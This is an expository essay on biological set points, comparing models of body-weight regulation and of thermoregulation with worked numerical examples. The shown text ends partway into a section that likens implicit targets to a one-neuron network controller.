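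The evolutionary review replies that the link between the limits comes from the model's assumptions, and that the limits can vary independently. Speakman's side has the stronger argument, though not decisively. Higginson and colleagues calculated the optimal limits, while the drift explanation concerns how far genes can move the limits from that optimum when doing so does little harm. Their own results suggest that the harm is small at the upper limit. A slightly larger reserve greatly reduces the chance of starving when reserves are low but hardly matters when they are high, and the danger from predators rises only slowly with fat, so being too fat is much less harmful than being too thin. Müller and colleagues add that limits moving in parallel would shift everyone's weight alike, whereas the distribution of BMI in western populations is skewed. That pattern fits drifting upper limits,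 but it would also appear if people differed in how strongly they respond to plentiful food.

Wells objects more broadly that these models give every adult the same reasons to be fat or thin, when fat is more useful to some people than to others. Infants need it to fight infections, and women draw on it to feed a baby when food is scarce. Wells proposes a "crafty genotype" that adjusts fat storage to a person's age, sex and experience. Upper and lower limits could still exist under this proposal, but they would have to change over a lifetime.

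### Two basic models and an unknown variable

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues describe two primary models, the set point and dynamic equilibrium, and four secondary models derived from them: the settling point in their sense, the Hall–Guo model, the operating point and the dual intervention point. Speakman and Hall similarly describe the two primary models as the ends of a continuum of feedback gain. In the worked example, dynamic equilibrium has a gain of 0, and a lipostat with a very high gain would keep weight very close to 70 kg. The dual intervention point model has no single position on this continuum because its gain jumps when weight crosses a limit. Speakman and Hall also list an "adiposity force" model, in which, as Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues explain it, fat tissue actively accumulates lipid in anticipation of scarcity.

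The rival models explain obesity differently. If people have a set point, an obese person's system has failed to prevent weight gain. If they have two limits, the system may be working normally but tolerate a wide range of weights. A person with a set point should resist a small disturbance, whatever their weight, whereas a person well inside two limits should not resist it at all. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues consider this difference the most useful one to test, and say that such experiments are lacking.

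Nobody has established which quantity the body controls, either. Fat is the usual candidate, but it makes up from 5% to more than 45% of body mass, so controlling fat alone would not keep total weight constant. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues review proposals that the body senses its weight through pressure on the legs, or that it defends its lean tissue or its glycogen, the carbohydrate stored in muscle and liver. Müller and colleagues think the body is more likely to control energy expenditure than weight. If researchers track the wrong quantity, a working controller could look broken. For example, if the body defends lean tissue, someone who has lost muscle on a diet may keep overeating until the muscle returns, and by then have gained more fat than they lost.

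## What happens to body weight when it is pushed?

### Starvation and refeeding

Between November 1944 and December 1945, Keys and colleagues at the University of Minnesota underfed healthy men of normal weight for 24 weeks and then fed them again. The men lost at least a quarter of their weight. They also developed physical and psychological symptoms that *Fasting* compares to those of eating disorders.

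Jacquet, Schutz and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the records in *How dieting might make some fatter*. Thirty-two men completed the starvation and 12 weeks of controlled refeeding. Twelve of them stayed for another eight weeks, when they could eat as much as they liked, and they overate. This combined a release test with an effort test, and the overeating rules out the idea that people simply return to a fixed intake.

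The twelve men also overshot, ending up with an average of 4 kg more fat than before the experiment. The excess ranged from 0 to 9 kg and was largest in the leanest men. A lipostat that controlled only fat should have curbed their appetite once they had regained the lost fat. But eleven still lacked some lean tissue, and Jacquet and colleagues argue that such a shortage also drives appetite. The men's bodies also burned less energy than expected for as long as fat was missing, which helped fat return sooner than muscle.

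Suppose a man loses 17 kg, of which 12 kg is lean tissue and 5 kg is fat. If lean tissue makes up only four sevenths of the weight he regains, he has to regain 21 kg to recover all 12 kg of it. The other 9 kg is fat, which is 4 kg more than he lost. In general,

fat overshoot = (*γ* − 1) × weight lost,

where *γ* is the lean share of the lost weight divided by the lean share of the regained weight. Here *γ* is about 1.24. The formula assumes that overeating stops when lean tissue has fully recovered. The experiment ended before most of the men reached that point, so Jacquet and colleagues had to extrapolate.

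The Minnesota study provides little evidence about ordinary diets. Losing a quarter of one's weight would take almost anyone below the lower limit in the dual intervention point model, so both that model and the lipostat model predict a strong response.

### Energy expenditure after weight loss

In 1995 Leibel and colleagues tested smaller weight changes. They measured the energy expenditure of obese and never-obese people at their usual weight, and again while a controlled diet held them about 10% below or above it. At the lower weight, never-obese people burned about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day less for each kilogram of fat-free tissue, and obese people about 8 kcal less. At the higher weight, never-obese people burned about 9 kcal more per kilogram, and obese people about 8 kcal more. For someone with 50 kg of fat-free tissue, 6 kcal per kilogram comes to 300 kcal a day.

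These figures are per kilogram of fat-free tissue, which removes much of the passive effect of having a smaller or larger body. They therefore come close to a proper effort test, and they show opposition to both weight gain and weight loss. The obese participants opposed changes from their own high weight about as strongly as the others opposed changes from a lower one.

The duration of the drop in resting expenditure is harder to reconcile with a simple controller. *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* cites a study of 14 contestants from *The Biggest Loser* whose resting expenditure was still low six years after they lost weight, even though all but one had regained weight. A lipostat's correction should fade as weight returns to the set point, so a drop that outlasts the regain may be a lasting effect of the weight loss rather than a correction for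 it. After gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes food past part of the gut, resting expenditure fell at first but returned to normal within a year, which is unexpected if the body was still defending its old weight.

### A loss that patients don't notice

Dieters know they are dieting, so their eating reflects their intentions as well as their physiology. Diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors avoid this problem. They make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, so a patient loses about 300 kcal a day without being directly aware of it.

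In *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016) used data from a 52-week trial of one such drug, canagliflozin. They analysed 153 patients who took it; the placebo group had 89, according to NIDDK, the US institute for diabetes and digestive disease research. They used a mathematical model to estimate how much each patient ate from changes in the patient's weight. For every kilogram they lost, patients ate about 100 kcal a day more than before. This increase was more than three times the accompanying fall in energy expenditure.

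The result is the closest thing to a measurement of loop gain for human weight. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau* (Hall, 2023) gives corresponding figures of 95 kcal a day per kilogram for appetite and about 25 for expenditure, so *G* is 95/25, or 3.8. In megajoules these are 0.40 and 0.10, which happen to match the invented figures for the man with a lipostat in the previous section. The 25 kcal includes some active saving of energy, so the true gain may be higher.

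These numbers also predict about the right amount of weight loss. If only expenditure responded, a drain of 300 kcal a day would eventually remove 300/25 = 12 kg. If appetite also responded, it would remove 300/120 = 2.5 kg. *Exploring the disconnect* reports that patients on another drug of this type, empagliflozin, lost about 3 kg when the predicted loss was about 11 kg, and that by the end of the study they were eating about 270 kcal a day more. *SGLT-2i* reports that weight loss across the whole class of drugs falls short of the predicted loss by 50–75%.

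But *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* points out that the increase in eating was inferred rather than observed. The inferred intake would be too high if, for instance, patients lost less glucose than the model assumed. The 24-week SEESAW trial found no consistent change in appetite or in several gut hormones that affect it.

Rajeev, Roberts and colleagues looked for the extra eating directly in *No evidence of compensatory changes in energy balance* (2023). They gave patients a third such drug, dapagliflozin, for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, and served them pasta at the end of each period. The 49 patients in the analysis ate an average of 433 g on the drug and 428 g on the placebo.

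The trial was too imprecise to refute Polidori and colleagues' estimate. Patients lost about 2 kg more on the drug than on the placebo, which by that estimate implies about 200 kcal of extra food a day. For someone who normally eats 2,500 kcal, that is 8%, or about 34 g of a 428 g meal. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 128 g less to 139 g more. A gain of about 4 therefore remains plausible, though it depends on a model.

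### Forced overfeeding

Researchers can raise an animal's weight by feeding it liquid food through a stomach tube. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* reports that the animals respond by eating less, and that they stop eating altogether if the infusion is large enough. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days after prolonged overfeeding. That is a tiny sample, but force-fed rodents show a similar lasting loss of appetite.

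In Ethan Sims's Vermont State Prison study, only a few prisoners gained weight easily during ten weeks of overfeeding, and most struggled to gain it. In another experiment, identical twins each ate 84,000 kcal more than they needed and gained about 8 kg. After four months of living normally, they had lost 7 kg, including most of the extra fat.

The response also seems to depend on how long the overfeeding lasts. People did not eat less after three days of overfeeding, but they did after 21 days. This could mean that the defence starts only above some threshold of fat, as in the dual intervention point model, or that it takes time to build up. In a study cited by Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues, people who overate for six weeks and then ate freely lost an average of 55% of what they had gained over the next six weeks.

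Small weight gains can persist. People gain about half a kilogram on average over the holidays and don't lose all of it before the next holiday season. This gain occurs mainly in people who are already overweight. In contrast, some healthy people with a body mass index of 17.5 or less who want to gain weight find it difficult.

### The search for a signal besides leptin

Leptin doesn't seem to explain why an animal eats very little after researchers stop overfeeding it. Its level rises steeply during overfeeding but returns to normal within a couple of days afterward, while the animal is still eating very little.

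Rats with defective leptin receptors also eat less during an infusion, but they go back to overeating within a day after it stops. So normal animals need leptin for the lasting response, even though their leptin level does not stay high. A burst of leptin might change the brain's feeding circuits for some time afterward.

Another partial explanation comes from the operating point model of Bar and colleagues, in which leptin depends on fat multiplied by recent food intake. An animal with 20% more fat than usual could therefore have normal leptin while eating about 17% less. This explains a moderate loss of appetite, but not why a monkey would eat nothing for weeks.

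Other experiments point to a substance besides leptin. Hulsey and Martin separated an extract of fat tissue from overfed rats into parts by molecular size. One part, with molecules of 30 to 100 kilodaltons, reduced eating and body weight when they injected it into rodents' brains daily for a week. Leptin weighs only 16 kilodaltons, but it can attach to larger proteins, so that part might have contained it. In another study, fluid in which researchers had kept fat tissue from overfed rats reduced eating by 78% in mice that lack leptin. The amount of leptin in the fluid had no effect on its own, and it took about 20 times as much to match the fluid's effect.

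Nobody has identified the substance. Like leptin, it would probably be a measurement and not the reference signal.

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite a trial in which injections raised people's leptin to 19 times the placebo group's level, but weight loss was moderate and varied greatly from person to person. Low leptin has much clearer effects, so many researchers now regard leptin mainly as a starvation signal.

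### Carrying extra weight

The body might also sense its weight mechanically. Advocates of the "gravitostat" propose that cells in the leg bones detect load and that the brain reduces appetite when the load rises. In 2018 Jansson and colleagues reported a test in obese rats and mice. They implanted capsules weighing about 15% of body weight in some animals and light capsules in others. The animals with heavy capsules ate less and lost enough weight to offset much of the added load, and the effect did not require leptin. In 2020 members of the same Swedish group reported a trial in which obese people wore weighted vests for eight hours a day. After three weeks, those whose vests weighed 11% of their body weight had lost about 1.4% more of their own weight than those with light vests.

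This design is clever because it separates load from fat, which normally rise together. But a load also makes movement more tiring and may be uncomfortable, so the weight loss alone does not show that the legs contain a sensor. Three weeks is also too short to show where weight would settle. The main evidence comes from one group, so independent replication matters. Supporters of the hypothesis also have to explain why the load of a person's own fat doesn't prevent obesity. They suggest that people who sit all day take the load off their legs.

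### Changing the food and the surroundings

Changing an animal's diet tests how its weight responds to a change in environment. Müller and colleagues describe rats that overate and gained weight on food rich in fat and sugar, then returned to the weight of ordinary rats when put back on a normal diet. The review presents this as evidence for an inherited set point, but the result fits a settling point equally well, since the rats' weight rose when the food changed and fell when it changed back. Rats that regained weight after underfeeding are slightly more informative, because they returned to the weight they would have reached by then through normal growth, so any target would have to change with age.

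Other results show that rats adjust how much they eat. When researchers diluted the rats' food or raised their metabolic rate, the rats ate enough extra to keep their normal weight.

How an animal loses weight may also affect whether it regains the weight. Obese mice that lost weight quickly on small rations overate when food became unlimited. They regained weight faster than mice that had never been obese gained it on a high-fat diet. Obese mice that could eat as much as they liked of a low-calorie food lost weight slowly, did not overeat and stayed lighter. *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* warns that the contrast between fast and slow loss still lacks solid proof. The second group also had a new diet and unlimited food. The new diet may have lowered the weight that these mice defended, while the rations may only have forced the other mice below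 theirs.

The largest test of how environment affects people's weight is a natural experiment. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that the share of adults worldwide with obesity rose from 4.6% in 1980 to 14.0% in 2019. They also compare Pima people in a remote part of Mexico with Pima people in the United States, where food is more plentiful and daily life takes less effort. Body mass index ranged from about 16 to 36 in Mexico and from about 16 to 70 in the United States. If everyone had the same loop gain, the bottom of the range should have been higher in the United States too, so people must differ either in how strongly they resist weight gain or in where resistance begins.

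### Starting and stopping weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates a second hormone. Both drugs greatly reduce how much people eat. *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure* reports that after 20 weeks on a high oral dose of semaglutide, people ate 241 kcal less at a single lunch than people on a placebo.

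Hall asked whether such drugs only push appetite down or also weaken the feedback that pushes it back up. In his model, the change in daily energy intake is

−*P* − *k*Δ*W*,

where Δ*W* is the change in weight, *P* is the lasting push from the treatment and *k* is how strongly appetite responds to each kilogram. He chose *P* and *k* to match average weight curves from published trials. If expenditure falls by 25 kcal a day per kilogram lost, weight loss should stop at about *P*/(*k* + 25) kilograms. The last two columns of the table use this simplified formula.

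| Treatment | Push *P* (kcal/day) | Appetite feedback *k* (kcal/day per kg) | Loss at plateau | Loss if *k* stayed at 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive dieting | 830 | 82 | 8 kg | 7 kg |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | 18 kg | 11 kg |
| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | 21 kg | 13 kg |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 43 kg | 30 kg |

On this analysis, the drugs and the operation roughly halve the feedback, which would explain why people treated with them keep losing weight for about two years while dieters stop within a year. These preliminary estimates come from fitting curves to group averages, and people on semaglutide lost less fat than the model predicted.

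The same equation can also describe a lower set point. Since

−*P* − *k*Δ*W* = −*k*(Δ*W* + *P*/*k*),

a push of 1,300 kcal a day with *k* at 49 has the same effect as moving a reference down by 27 kg. But by this reasoning, the dieters' reference moved down by 10 kg, although they had to resist growing hunger every day. What people feel and do at the new weight can separate the two cases, even though the equation can't.

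Most people regain weight when they stop taking semaglutide or tirzepatide. In an extension of the STEP 1 trial, people who had lost about 17% of their weight on semaglutide regained two thirds of the loss in the year after stopping. In the SURMOUNT-4 trial, people lost about 21% in 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Those who were then switched to a placebo regained a little over half of it within a year.

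A settling point also predicts regain, so regain alone does not show that their bodies had been defending the old weight. If people eat as they did before treatment, their weight returns to its old value without any defence, as it did for the dieting man in the first section.

The speed of return should be more informative. In the previous section's equation, the change in expenditure alone closes about 70% of a gap in a year. Adding appetite feedback of 0.4 megajoules a day per kilogram closes the gap five times as fast.

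| After the push ends | Share of the change that people reversed | Passive prediction | Prediction with appetite feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks after six weeks of overfeeding | 55% | 13% | 50% |
| Four months after the twins' overfeeding | 88% | 33% | 87% |
| One year after stopping semaglutide | 67% | 70% | over 99% |
| One year after stopping tirzepatide | 53% | 70% | over 99% |

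The overfed volunteers lost the extra weight about as fast as the feedback model predicts, but the people who stopped taking drugs regained weight no faster than a passive body would. Taken at face value, this suggests that people resist weight gain more strongly than weight loss, the opposite of what most physiologists believe.

A more likely explanation is that most people want to be lighter, which speeds up the loss after overfeeding and slows the regain after treatment. Some of the weight gained from overfeeding is also water, which is lost quickly, and the drugs might still affect appetite after treatment ends. The speed of regain is therefore poor evidence about set points. A better test would measure how much people eat after they stop treatment. If they return to their old intake, dynamic equilibrium is enough to explain the regain. If they eat more than they did before they lost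 weight, as the Minnesota men did, their appetite is responding to the lost weight.

### Which models survive

Dynamic equilibrium with a fixed intake can't fully explain body weight. It fails for starved men and overfed animals, and probably for patients who lose glucose in their urine. A single, tightly held set point also fails, because weight changes too much with diet and surroundings.

The dual intervention point model explains the spread of obesity and the Pima comparison well, but it doesn't explain modest weight losses as well. A heavy person who loses 5 kg should still be far above the lower limit, so the body should not oppose the loss. Yet Leibel and colleagues found that expenditure fell in obese people who were 10% below their usual weight, and many patients on SGLT2 inhibitors are obese too. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues treat this as a major criticism of the model. They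 also note that only some dieting trials find increased hunger, which is some evidence for the model. In one study, people who ate freely from a diet low in ultra-processed food lost about 2% of their weight in two weeks, with no apparent change in appetite.

A proportional lipostat with a gain of about 4 fits the modest losses but makes obesity hard to explain. Holding someone 15 kg above the target would take a constant extra drive to eat of 15 × 120 = 1,800 kcal a day, more than ordinary snacks and advertising could plausibly produce. Without appetite feedback, 375 kcal a day would be enough. Either appetite resists gain much less than it resists loss, or the defended level rises as people grow heavier.

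Both are probably true to some extent. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite evidence that responses to gain are weaker, though they were strong in the twins and the monkeys after a large, fast gain. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* suggests that inflammation in the hypothalamus contributes to a rising level. The best human evidence for a rising level is that obese people's bodies resist both gain and loss from their high weight, but this compares different people. To show that the level moves, researchers would have to find the same resistance in one person before and after a long period of weight gain.

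The evidence therefore suggests that moderate feedback keeps body weight near a level that can shift, and that the body resists weight loss more strongly than slow gain. This doesn't require a reference signal. In Wirtshafter and Davis's model, tastier food or weaker feedback would raise the defended weight without changing any stored target.

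## Does body temperature have one set point or several independent loops?

Mammals hold their core temperature, the temperature deep inside the body, much steadier than their weight. Researchers can heat or cool the brain directly, which allows more precise tests than overfeeding does in studies of weight. In the 1960s, leading physiologists thought the hypothalamus contained a thermostat with a single reference. Most specialists now reject that idea, though they disagree about what should replace it.

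### The hypothalamic thermostat

In the classical model, one controller in the hypothalamus compares body temperature with a reference and uses the difference to direct every effector. The effectors include skin blood vessels, which widen to release heat and narrow to retain it, sweating, panting, shivering, and behaviour such as moving into the shade. Many mammals also have brown fat, which burns fuel to make heat. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, recalls teaching this model to medical students as one of the best examples of a homeostatic circuit.

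The evidence for a single set point was good. According to Mitchell and colleagues, changing the temperature of a mammal's hypothalamus by about 1 °C can trigger the animal's full range of involuntary responses to heat or cold. Some neurons there fire faster or slower as their temperature changes, so they could be the sensor. Others fire at the same rate at any temperature, and in 1965 the physiologist James Hardy proposed that they supplied the reference signal. A movable reference also explained why a feverish person shivers when already hot, and why a woman having a hot flush sweats before her temperature has changed.

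Steady firing is weak evidence for a reference signal, because a neuron that has nothing to do with temperature would also fire steadily. Treating hypothalamic temperature as the measured variable also caused problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe pigs whose hypothalamic temperature often drifted by 1 °C without any apparent response from their effectors. Some mammals can also cool the hypothalamus without cooling the rest of the body. Hypothalamic temperature therefore can't be the only temperature the body regulates.

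One repair is to suppose that the brain regulates a weighted average of core and skin temperature:

integrated temperature = *w* × core temperature + (1 − *w*) × skin temperature.

Suppose *w* is 0.9, the core is at 37 °C and the skin is at 33 °C. The integrated temperature is then 36.6 °C. If the skin cools to 28 °C, the core has to warm to about 37.6 °C to restore the average. This could explain why the core temperature of armadillos rose when they were out in the cold, an odd observation that Mitchell and colleagues discuss in a companion review. But if there is only one integrated temperature, every effector should respond to the same mixture of core and skin temperatures.

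### Separate loops that share a temperature

Effectors appear to weight skin and core temperature differently. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, reports that behaviour depends more on skin temperature, while involuntary responses depend more on core temperature. Among the involuntary responses, defences against cold depend more on skin temperature than defences against heat do. No single weighting fits this pattern. Much of the evidence comes from rats, and Romanovsky warns against applying it directly to humans, whose larger bodies change temperature more slowly.

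The physiologist Evelyn Satinoff proposed in 1978 that each effector has its own feedback loop and that the loops form a hierarchy. Romanovsky went further and described a federation of independent *thermoeffector loops*, each with its own combination of sensors, nerve pathway and threshold. In rats, for instance, commands for brown fat and for the skin's blood vessels travel by similar but not identical routes through the sympathetic nerves. Commands for shivering take a substantially different route to the neurons that drive the muscles.

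The loops don't need a coordinator, and nobody has found one. When an animal starts to cool, the blood vessels in its skin narrow, and it shivers only if its body temperature keeps falling to a lower threshold. Imeri points out that the response that uses less energy comes first simply because its threshold is closer to the normal temperature. Each loop affects the others only by changing the body temperature to which they all respond.

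A threshold doesn't need a signal of its own either. In a model by Kobayashi and colleagues, which Romanovsky largely adopts, a sensory neuron connects through other neurons to an effector. The neuron begins to fire when it reaches a certain temperature, and if enough such neurons fire, the effector responds. The threshold is thus a property of the cells and their connections. It is an implicit set point, as defined in the first section, but for one effector rather than the whole body.

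### A person with two thresholds

The *interthreshold zone* is the range between the temperature at which shivering starts and the higher temperature at which sweating starts. Romanovsky proposed the term *balance point* for the level at which body temperature stabilizes, where the body gains and loses heat at the same rate, whatever its effectors are doing.

In a simplified example that leaves out skin temperature and changes in blood flow, a resting person produces 80 watts of heat and passively loses 8 watts for each degree by which core temperature exceeds room temperature. In a 27 °C room, production and loss are equal at a core temperature of 37 °C. Sweating starts at 37.2 °C and removes 72 watts for each degree above that, while shivering starts at 36.2 °C and adds 72 watts for each degree below that. Each loop therefore has a gain of 72/8 = 9 when active.

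| Room | Shivering threshold | Sweating threshold | Balance point | Active effectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 °C | 36.2 °C | 37.2 °C | 37.0 °C | none |
| 37 °C | 36.2 °C | 37.2 °C | 38.2 °C | sweating |
| 17 °C | 36.2 °C | 37.2 °C | 35.3 °C | shivering |
| 27 °C | 36.2 °C | 36.7 °C | 36.7 °C | sweating |
| 27 °C | 38.2 °C | 37.2 °C | 37.7 °C | both |
| 27 °C | 38.2 °C | 39.2 °C | 38.1 °C | shivering |

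In the first three rows, a change of 20 degrees in the room moves the person's temperature by only about 3 degrees, as if a thermostat were set to about 37 °C, but no part of this person is set to that temperature. Between the thresholds, body temperature follows the room degree for degree, as a settling point would, and outside them one of the loops resists further change. In the fourth row, the sweating threshold is half a degree lower, and the balance point drops from 37.0 to 36.7 °C, although the room and the shivering threshold are unchanged.

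In a real person, the blood vessels in the skin would widen or narrow before sweating or shivering began, so body temperature would stay between the two thresholds over a wider range of room temperatures. A warm-blooded animal always has at least one effector running, as the first section noted, so in the central zone where Imeri describes no effector as active, the body probably still regulates its temperature, but without sweating or shivering.

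The fifth row shows a danger of independent loops. If only the shivering threshold rises by 2 degrees, the person shivers and sweats at the same time, making 39 watts of extra heat while losing 33 watts through sweat. This rarely happens in practice, so either one controller moves both thresholds or something else keeps the shivering threshold below the sweating threshold.

### Evidence that the loops come apart

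Brain damage can impair a rat's involuntary defences against heat and cold without stopping it from seeking a suitable temperature. Romanovsky cites a study by Almeida and colleagues that used six tests of this behaviour. The rats needed an intact preoptic area, the supposed site of the thermostat, for their involuntary responses but not for seeking warmth or coolness.

The single thermostat's comparator could be somewhere else, with the preoptic area only passing its commands to the involuntary effectors, but most of the evidence for a single thermostat came from the preoptic area. Involuntary and behavioural control aren't completely separate either, because the preoptic area can influence behaviour that doesn't depend on it. In another study that Romanovsky cites, rats in a hot chamber could trigger a cool breeze by moving to a particular spot. An injection of strong salt solution made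 them do this more, and neurons in the preoptic area contributed to the increase.

Illness can move one threshold without the other. In endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to bacterial toxins, the hypothalamic temperature at which animals start making extra heat falls by about 2 °C, but the temperature at which rats widen the blood vessels in their tails falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. If the shivering threshold alone fell by 2 °C in the person from the example, the interthreshold zone would widen from 1 °C to 3 °C. In a 25 °C room, the person would cool from 36.1 to 35.0 °C and stop shivering.

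Critics object that an animal in shock has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't widen them to release heat. Romanovsky replies that the purpose of a response doesn't matter if the thresholds can move independently. The reply is only partly convincing, because blood pressure could also act directly on the vessels in a body with a single temperature reference. The nitrous oxide experiments described by Kaiyala and Ramsay are harder to explain with a single reference, because the rats produced extra heat while choosing cooler surroundings.

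The response to heat also depends on where it is applied. Heating a ram's scrotum can lower the animal's core temperature by several degrees, but heating an equal area of skin on the trunk does not. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the fall to a local network that protects the scrotum, and call it an open question why the rest of the system doesn't correct it. A controller that responded to a single integrated temperature would have to give this small area extraordinary weight to produce the same effect.

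### Fever moves several effectors together

Fever is the strongest evidence for a single set point. As a fever begins, people shiver, the vessels in their skin narrow and they get under blankets, even though they are already warmer than usual, whereas a marathon runner at the same temperature sweats. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, a 2026 paper on medical teaching, describes fever as a rise in the target from 37 to 39 °C, with the warming responses ending once the body reaches 39 °C. Completely independent loops would be very unlikely to all change in the same direction at once.

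In Romanovsky's account, as Imeri explains it, illness raises the thresholds of the various loops and so raises the balance point. The last row of the table shows this for two loops. The account still requires a common cause for the higher thresholds, and researchers have found one in prostaglandin E2 (PGE2), which cells lining the brain's blood vessels make during an infection.

PGE2 acts on EP3 receptors, which many preoptic neurons carry. The review *Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever* describes animals that could not develop a normal fever. When researchers restored PGE2 production in the preoptic area, the animals' temperature responded to a bacterial toxin again. *Central regulation of brown adipose tissue thermogenesis and energy homeostasis* explains how PGE2 can influence more than one effector. Neurons with EP3 receptors normally inhibit other neurons that activate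 brown fat and narrow the blood vessels in the skin. PGE2 quiets the EP3 neurons, which releases both effectors from inhibition.

### Neurons that raise or lower body temperature

Nakamura, Yahiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prostaglandin EP3 receptor–expressing preoptic neurons bidirectionally control body temperature*, tested whether these neurons also matter in healthy animals. They kept rats at different temperatures for two hours, then looked for Fos, a protein that indicates recent neuronal activity. About 16% of the EP3 neurons contained Fos at 36 °C, compared with about 3% at 24 °C and 2% at 4 °C. The neurons therefore respond to heat but not to cold. When the researchers injected PGE2 into the brain before exposing rats to heat, core temperature rose by about 3 °C and fewer EP3 neurons became active.

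The researchers then stimulated or inhibited the EP3 neurons with a drug, using a method that makes chosen neurons respond to it. At room temperature, stimulation cooled the rats by increasing heat loss. Inhibition warmed them and activated brown fat, as in a fever. This fits earlier experiments showing that when the fibres descending from the preoptic area are cut, brown fat produces heat and skin vessels narrow uncontrollably, and the animal can die of overheating.

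The EP3 neurons clearly affect more than one effector, and in both directions, but *Nagoya University's news release* on the study overstates their role by calling them "master neurons" for body temperature. The reported effects were on involuntary responses, and rats can seek warmth or coolness without an intact preoptic area. Other preoptic neurons can also change body temperature. In *Opposing actions of co-released GABA and neurotensin*, Tabarean and Yang (2024) used light to stimulate preoptic neurons that contain the signaling molecule neurotensin, and the mice became slightly warmer.

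The number of neuron types involved is also uncertain. *QPLOT Neurons*, a 2021 review, argues that several genetic markers, including the EP3 receptor, identify largely the same population. *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* warns that most of the markers used in such work occur in several populations. Activating every preoptic neuron with a given marker may therefore activate several circuits, in which case a joint response would be weak evidence for a common controller.

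### Is a shared input a reference signal?

Defenders of separate loops can reply that fever shows only that the loops share an input. Researchers can check this reply with the earlier test for a reference signal. Such a signal should stay steady when something displaces body temperature but change when the defended temperature changes.

The EP3 neurons fail the first part because they become more active in the heat. They look more like a link between the sensors and the effectors. Changing their activity changes body temperature, but that doesn't make them a reference signal, just as connecting a furnace directly to the mains warms a room without making the furnace's wiring a reference signal.

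PGE2 is a better candidate. It rises in fever, and injecting it raises body temperature. According to *QPLOT Neurons*, local changes in hypothalamic temperature don't seem to alter its concentration, but this mechanism may operate only during inflammation. If so, PGE2 raises an existing target but doesn't set the normal one. Similarly, adding weight to the sleeve of a Watt governor raises the speed of an engine that already ran steadily without it.

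The size of the shifts matters too. A change in a single reference should move every threshold by the same amount. With separate loops and a shared input *p*, the threshold of loop *i* is

*t*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ*p*,

where *t*ᵢ is its normal threshold and *k*ᵢ is its sensitivity to the input. The same dose of PGE2 could then raise the shivering threshold by 2 degrees and the sweating threshold by only 1. Researchers could measure both thresholds at several doses. Unequal shifts would count against a single reference. Equal shifts would not prove that there is one, because evolution could have given separate loops similar sensitivities to prevent them from working against each other.

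Existing evidence favours the view that fever shifts several loops through a shared input, rather than raising a single set point. Romanovsky cites studies in rodents suggesting that two brain regions, the paraventricular nucleus and the locus coeruleus, help produce extra heat in response to PGE2 or bacterial toxin, but not in response to cold. If fever only raised a reference in the circuit that normally responds to cold, both responses should follow the same route from that circuit to the effectors. The same kind of toxin can also cause either fever, in which the loops' thresholds rise together, or shock, in which they separate. The thresholds therefore seem to rise together in fever because of how the illness acts on each loop.

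A threshold might also move because connections change. Nakamura and colleagues found that long exposure to heat increased the number of nerve endings through which EP3 neurons inhibit neurons further along the pathway. This could help animals tolerate heat. If it does so by shifting a threshold, the strength of the connections sets the new target, and no signal has to represent it.

### What physiologists now mean by "set point"

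Romanovsky wanted to abandon the term "set point". He wrote that almost everyone had given up its original meaning, an outside reference signal in a unified control system. He added that researchers still used it for an internal property of such a system, which he considered wrong, and for the threshold of a single loop or the regulated body temperature, which he considered confusing.

In their 2025 review, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "set point" for the threshold of an individual effector. They point out that Romanovsky's balance point is what control engineers call the operating point, so it can't replace the set point. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, uses both terms this way. Thresholds can count as set points for individual effectors, while the balance point results from all the effectors and the signals that drive them. Dehydration, for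 example, can reduce sweating and restrict blood flow to the skin, so core temperature stabilizes at a higher level.

In this usage, the body's responses also do not return its temperature to the set point, contrary to common belief. In the companion review, Mitchell and colleagues find no evidence that any animal regulates its temperature by integral control. During steady exercise, core temperature stays raised for as long as the exercise continues, as it would under proportional control.

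*Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (Lim, 2020) still describes the brain as regulating temperature around a set point, and calls the signals from blood and skin "reference temperatures", although they are measurements. Among specialists, Mitchell and colleagues accept separate thresholds but still describe the regulated variable as one integrated temperature, whereas Romanovsky thinks the body has no need to compute one. In the newer terminology, the feverish person in the last row of the table has a set point of 38.2 °C for shivering, a set point of 39.2 °C for sweating and a balance point of 38.1 °C.

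## Where does a trained network keep what it pursues?

An animal's threshold for shivering can depend on its sensory neurons and their connections, without any signal that represents the threshold. An artificial neural network can hold a target in the same way, and a single neuron can illustrate this.

### A controller made of one neuron

Suppose a neuron receives a room's temperature *x*, and its output sets how fast a device heats or cools the room, in degrees an hour. The output is *b* − *wx*, where training fixes *b* and *w*. With *b* = 6 and *w* = 0.3, the output is zero at 6/0.3 = 20 °C. The device heats the room when it is colder than that and cools it when it is warmer. Doubling both numbers leaves the target at 20 °C, but the device then corrects any deviation twice as fast.

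In the table, the outside temperature is assumed to be 5 °C, and the room drifts towards it at 0.1 °C an hour for each degree of difference.

| *b* | *w* | Target *b*/*w* | Loop gain | Room's resting temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3 | 20 °C | 3 | 16.3 °C |
| 12 | 0.6 | 20 °C | 6 | 17.9 °C |
| 7.5 | 0.3 | 25 °C | 3 | 20.0 °C |
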